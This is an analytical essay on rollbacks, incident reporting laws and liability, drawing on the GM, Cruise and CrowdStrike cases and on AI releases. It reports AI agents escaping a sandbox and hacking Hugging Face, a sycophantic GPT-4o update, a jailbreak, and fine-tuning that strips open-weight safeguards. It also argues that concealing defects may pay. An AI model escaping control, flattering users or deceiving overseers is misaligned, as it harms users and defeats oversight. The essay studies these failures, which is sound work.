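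GM finally began the recall in February 2014, and it grew to 2.6 million cars. By September 2015 the company had acknowledged 15 deaths, but DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reports 124 deaths linked to the switch, and Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* reports at least 169.

That month GM agreed to pay $900 million and accept an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years and promised to drop it if GM kept to the agreement. GM also agreed to spend $575 million settling most of the civil lawsuits, and Michigan Public (2015) reports that it had set aside $600 million for victims whom its 2009 bankruptcy barred from suing. These sums total nearly $2.1 billion, or about $800 for each recalled car.

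Hiding the defect was clearly a terrible decision in hindsight, but concealment may not always be. Companies that successfully hide a defect never appear in the records, so the known cases make concealment look riskier than it is. The people who made the decisions were also punished much less severely than the company. GM dismissed some employees, but prosecutors had charged none of them when the deal was announced. An employee who fears being blamed for a recall may still prefer to delay it.

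After the scandal, GM became much more willing to recall its cars. In 2014 it announced more than 80 recalls, covering about 30 million vehicles. Many of these were for older models, so they are evidence that GM was admitting existing defects, but not that it was designing safer cars.

### What Cruise left out of its report

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by GM, had to explain a more ambiguous accident. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, but didn't detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

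The next day, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report also left out the dragging. Later that day the company gave NHTSA the full video, but it didn't correct the report, and a further report ten days after the crash omitted the dragging too.

In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*.

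Losing its California driverless permits hurt Cruise far more than $2 million in fines. The state suspended the permits three weeks after the crash, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service across the US and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

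The state might have suspended Cruise over the dragging alone, so it is hard to tell how much the company's failure to disclose it contributed to the suspension. But a regulator that can't trust a company's reports has a good reason to keep its cars off the road. AI developers may face a similar risk as governments begin to rely on them for information about new models.

### Should companies pay less if they report themselves?

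Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed how lower fines can encourage violators to report themselves in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for a violation is $100 million and the authorities catch 10% of violators. A company that stays silent will pay $10 million on average. Companies will report themselves if doing so reduces the fine to slightly less than $10 million.

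The discount hardly weakens deterrence, because a violation costs the company about $10 million either way. The government also saves money, since it doesn't have to investigate companies that have confessed. An early report also lets the repair begin sooner when the company can still limit the harm, as an AI developer often can.

Too large a discount for self-reporting would make developers less careful. If a developer paid nothing after reporting itself, it could release a poorly tested model and report any harm afterward. The right discount depends on the chance of discovery, which regulators can only guess at. The discount should also apply only to fines, because reducing compensation would leave victims with less money when a company reported itself.

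By contrast, the GM and Cruise agreements gave the companies credit for cooperating after they had misled the regulator. Cruise offered to cooperate once it knew that the government had opened an investigation. Such credit helps investigators, but if it is as generous as the discount for an early report, a company has little reason to report a problem before anyone finds out.

### Can a plaintiff use a rollback as evidence?

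A developer might delay a rollback because it could be taken as an admission of fault. US federal courts address this through Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars an injured person from using a safety measure taken after the injury to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective. The injured person can still use the measure as evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company denies it.

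Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury. If a developer patches a fault in May and the patch fails, someone hurt in June can cite the May patch as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Many federal courts also don't treat a company's investigation as a safety measure, so its account of what went wrong may be admissible even when the rollback isn't. That could discourage detailed accounts like the one OpenAI published about GPT-4o, which are the most useful part of a rollback for other developers.

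State courts have their own rules, and California's is similar, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims. The judges thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unsafe, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep an improvement out of evidence. That argument is reasonable when injuries are easy to trace to the product, but weaker for chatbots, whose victims may struggle to prove the cause. Families are suing OpenAI in California's courts under strict liability, so the 1974 ruling could allow them to use safeguards the company added later as evidence.

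### What AI developers must now report

A duty to report incidents makes it an offence not to report one. California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines.

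| Law | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

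The American fines are small compared with what a developer might save by keeping quiet. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine raises the average cost of silence from $11 million to $11.1 million, while withdrawing costs $30 million. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, which would raise the average cost of silence to about $161 million. The EU's fine could change the decision if the developer believed that regulators would impose close to the maximum.

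SB 53 is meant to make reporting less embarrassing. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the public, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office must publish a summary every year, but Johnson (2025) reports that it will not identify the models involved. Confidentiality makes a report less damaging to the company, but it also keeps customers from avoiding an unsafe model. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so as of early December 2026 the public couldn't tell how many reports the state had received.

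A bigger weakness is that the law covers little. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says developers must report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, but safety evaluations are excluded. The law also covers some cases where a model dangerously deceives its developer outside a test. Developers probably wouldn't have to report a rollback like GPT-4o's. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that a company doesn't have to tell the state about a serious danger it has only discovered, though the law protects certain employees who report one. That should make a hidden danger more likely to be discovered, but only if those employees know about it and trust the protection.

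OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed these limits. A state official told lawmakers in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Voluntary disclosure lets a company choose what it reveals and when. OpenAI published its own account and let outside researchers investigate. However, it limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks earlier, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed incidents of their own, so one company's openness may make it easier for others to follow. But in September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, from May, that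 the company had not disclosed.

California's lawsuit over the break-in could persuade other developers that openness is risky. However, Hugging Face had discovered the attack on its own, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, and the case concerns OpenAI's conduct as well as the harm. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations. If the court punishes obstruction heavily but gives credit for prompt disclosure, the case could make developers more open.

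In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company wants developers to be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing as well (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). A rule that also made them report what they found would weaken one reason to stay silent, which is that a developer looks unusually careless when it alone admits to an incident. If all developers have to report, customers and regulators can compare its record with those of its rivals.

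## Which harms can a rollback not undo?

A rollback stops a faulty release from doing more harm, but it can't repair the harm already done or reach copies outside the developer's control. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed millions of computers. When a rollback would prevent most of the harm, a developer can reasonably test less. The danger is that the developer may test just as little when a rollback can't prevent the harm.

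### Detection, decision and reversal

A bad release stays in use while the developer notices the problem, decides what to do and switches versions. If it does harm at a steady rate r, the total is

r × (detection time + decision time + reversal time).

A faster rollback shortens only the last part of users' exposure to a harmful release. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o, but the first users had the sycophantic update for about five days, so an instant rollback would have cut their exposure by only about a fifth. To shorten the rest, a developer needs better monitoring and someone with the authority to act on weekends.

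The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily and stops when the old version returns. Neither was true of CrowdStrike's update.

### How one update crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for attacks. It runs in the core of the operating system, so a serious error in it can crash the whole machine. The company regularly sends it small files describing new kinds of attack.

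CrowdStrike released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The quick withdrawal spared computers that came online later. But Microsoft estimated that the update had already hit 8.5 million devices, according to Doan and Day's *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (2024). That is an average of about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes.

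Withdrawing the file didn't repair those computers. Someone had to fix each one by hand unless the organisation could automate the job, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. The number of Windows machines running Falcon was back to about 99% of its earlier level by 29 July, ten days after the 78-minute failure.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the file, which required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. Falcon crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Earlier files had accepted any value in the 21st position, so Falcon had never had to read it. The program that checked new files was also built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21.

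CrowdStrike released the July file partly because a stress test of this type of file had gone well in March and four earlier files had caused no trouble. Four successes are weak evidence of safety. Even if each file had a 20% chance of causing a crash, all four would still work 41% of the time. These four were even weaker evidence because none of them used the faulty part.

The company was more careful with new versions of Falcon itself. It tested them with its own staff, then with early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files went to everyone at once, so the computers of customers who had chosen an older version for safety could still crash.

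### Who paid, and what CrowdStrike changed

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the direct losses from the CrowdStrike outage for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It puts the losses at $1.9 billion for healthcare companies, $1.1 billion for banks and about $860 million for six airlines. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber insurance to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. The estimate came only five days after the outage and leaves out smaller companies and those outside the US.

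CrowdStrike's own reported expenses were less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. They came to $178 million after insurance in the two financial years to January 2026, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, and the company reported another $18 million for the next three months. These figures include legal and professional fees, so they don't measure what victims received. They exclude the discounts and free extras CrowdStrike gave customers, and any sales it lost. But most customers stayed, and CrowdStrike's annual recurring revenue grew by 24% in the year to April 2026, to $5.5 billion.

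Lawsuits over the CrowdStrike outage have produced little compensation so far. Judges dismissed suits by investors and by airline passengers, though the passengers appealed. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled 7,000 flights, is still suing for gross negligence. It argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). CrowdStrike's lawyer expects to win, or to owe no more than "single-digit millions of dollars". Some victims may have recovered their losses elsewhere. United Airlines' insurer is refusing to pay, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline in full (Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*).

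So CrowdStrike bore only a small part of the social cost, but that can't explain why it skipped the test. If Delta is right, the test would have cost almost nothing and saved CrowdStrike at least $196 million, so even a completely selfish company would have wanted to run it. Misplaced confidence is a better explanation than weak incentives.

The company changed its process quickly. It developed a check for the mismatch on the day of the outage and began using it eight days later. It now tests every new file, sends it to larger and larger groups of computers, pausing between groups, and lets customers choose when to receive it. It also hired two outside firms to review its software. Within a year it had added a feature that puts a computer into safe mode if it keeps crashing, according to CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO*. This feature addresses the harm that remained after the company withdrew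 the file.

These are CrowdStrike's own accounts, but the changes they describe are specific and address what went wrong. The changes suggest that a severe failure can make a company more careful even if others suffer most of the harm. They are weaker evidence about failures that a company can easily reverse, because this one took customers days to repair and made CrowdStrike notorious.

### Harm that is complete before anyone acts

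The sexualised images that Grok produced around the start of 2026 are a clear AI example of harm that a rollback cannot undo. When Grok posted an edited photograph of a real woman, other people could see and save it immediately. xAI limited the feature about two weeks after the trend began, which could prevent new images but not retrieve those already shared. Leaked personal data is similar because a developer cannot make people forget an address they have seen.

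A fast rollback can still limit the harm in such cases. If xAI had restricted the feature on the first day, it could have spared most of the later victims. A rollback is least useful when nearly all the harm happens at once, as when an AI agent deletes a company's files or helps someone carry out a single devastating attack.

### Harm that builds slowly

A chatbot that encourages a delusion may do little harm in one conversation but a great deal over several months. The developer may release several versions in that time, and complaints may not rise suddenly after any of them, so it can be hard to tell which version was responsible.

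The lawsuits over ChatGPT describe harm that a rollback cannot undo, although no court has decided whether ChatGPT caused it. Adam Raine's parents object to how OpenAI tested GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. If they are right, the April 2025 rollback removed an especially sycophantic update but restored an earlier version that was already dangerous.

A milder but better documented example is the 2025 fault that sent some requests to Claude to the wrong servers. Anthropic took a month to fix it, even though it made answers visibly worse. A developer could easily take longer to fix a fault that gradually makes some users more isolated.

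### Models that anyone can download

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. The company could replace the GPT-4o update with the previous version, but it couldn't take back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

A developer can stop offering an open-weight model, which makes it harder to find, and can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone switch. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that people who want to exploit a flaw have a reason to keep the version that contains it. The users a developer most needs to reach are therefore the least likely to install the correction.

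Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that even defences designed to resist this have generally failed after a few hundred training steps. They note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. The modified copies would keep working even if the original developers deleted their models.

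One benefit of open release is that outside researchers can study a model without the developer's permission, and may find faults that the developer missed or hid. Developers can't recall an openly released model, which is a reason to test it more thoroughly before publishing it, but doesn't by itself show that no model should be released openly.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a rollback?

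Suppose a failure would do $400 million of harm if the developer never withdrew the release, and an extra month of testing costs $10 million and cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 5%. Let s be the share of the harm that a rollback would prevent. The month of testing then saves society, on average,

5% × (1 − s) × $400 million.

| Share of harm a rollback prevents | Average saving from testing | Is testing worth $10 million? |
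|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2 million | No |
| 50% | $10 million | Break-even |
| 10% | $18 million | Yes |
| None | $20 million | Yes |

A developer that skips the month of testing makes the right choice in the first row and the wrong one in the last two. A developer that overestimates s could make this mistake even if it cared about everyone's losses as much as its own. Making the developer pay for all the harm would correct moral hazard, but the developer would still overestimate s until a failure revealed the error.

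Experience can make the estimate worse. A developer might have an ordinary fault in one release in ten, which does $10 million of harm even after a rollback, and a disaster in one release in 10,000, which does $1 trillion of harm before anyone can react. After 100 releases, the developer will probably have rolled back about ten and has a 99% chance of never having seen a disaster, so rollbacks will seem to work well. Yet disasters do an average of $100 million of harm per release, compared with $1 million from ordinary faults.

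The developer also has little financial reason to prevent the disaster, since it can't pay out more than it owns. If it is worth $50 billion, its expected loss from the disaster is only $5 million per release. These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if severe AI disasters are possible, a long series of successful rollbacks is poor evidence that they are unlikely.

Developers who understood this would take more care with releases they can't reverse. OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 fits that prediction. In April it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. A few months later it delayed its open-weight model over safety concerns, according to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. OpenAI also tested what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model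 whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The comparison is only suggestive. This was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since 2019, so it would have attracted extra attention anyway, and the embarrassment over GPT-4o was recent. Other developers were less cautious. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta released its Llama 4 models with open weights and published no assessment of them under its own safety framework. A developer that expects others to bear the consequences of a release won't become careful just because it can't reverse it.

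### Does releasing to a small group first solve the problem?

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a small group and checks for problems before extending it to more people. This can limit even irreversible harm, because fewer people are exposed to it. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1% of the computers that it eventually crashed, and had waited for the results, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The fault was ideal for this method because it appeared almost immediately, affected ordinary machines and was obvious.

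The method works much less well when the harm is rare. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million. A trial with 100,000 users has only about a 10% chance of harming anyone, so it will probably find nothing. A full release to 500 million people would then harm about 500.

Each stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear and for the developer to notice it. OpenAI extended the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days but did not recognise the problem until the third or fourth day. Holding the update at 10% of users over that weekend would have exposed far fewer people, although fewer complaints might also have delayed the discovery. The earlier trial had not helped because the people in it liked the flattery. Even a two-week stage is too short to catch a harm that takes three months to develop.

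A small group of trusted testers may also be less inclined to misuse a model than the public. Claude Fable 5 went offline three days after its launch because of a newly reported jailbreak, despite thousands of hours of outside testing. Trusted testers are useful, but they can't reproduce the effort of everyone who might want to misuse a model.

Staging has drawbacks too. A security company that delays an update leaves some customers exposed to new attacks. A developer might also test less before the first stage because it expects to find any problems during that stage, which would shift the risk onto the first users.

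A developer can host an open-weight model before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe several intermediate steps. The developer can let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, where it can monitor them. It can also keep part of the model on those servers and let users run the rest, though this slows the model and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encryption could in principle let people hold a copy that works only with the developer's help, but current methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and leading models have many billions.

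These steps give the developer information, but publishing the weights is still irreversible, so waiting is valuable even when immediate publication looks worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model would bring $300 million in benefits, with a 10% chance of also causing $2 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $100 million on average. If the developer could host the model for six months, learn for certain whether it was dangerous, and publish only if it wasn't, waiting would be worth $220 million on average, after subtracting $50 million for delayed benefits.

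Waiting is still the better choice here if the trial has at least a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous model. A trial may reach that threshold for accidents and ordinary misuse. It is less likely to reach it for a determined attacker, who can avoid the developer's monitored service and wait for the weights to be released.
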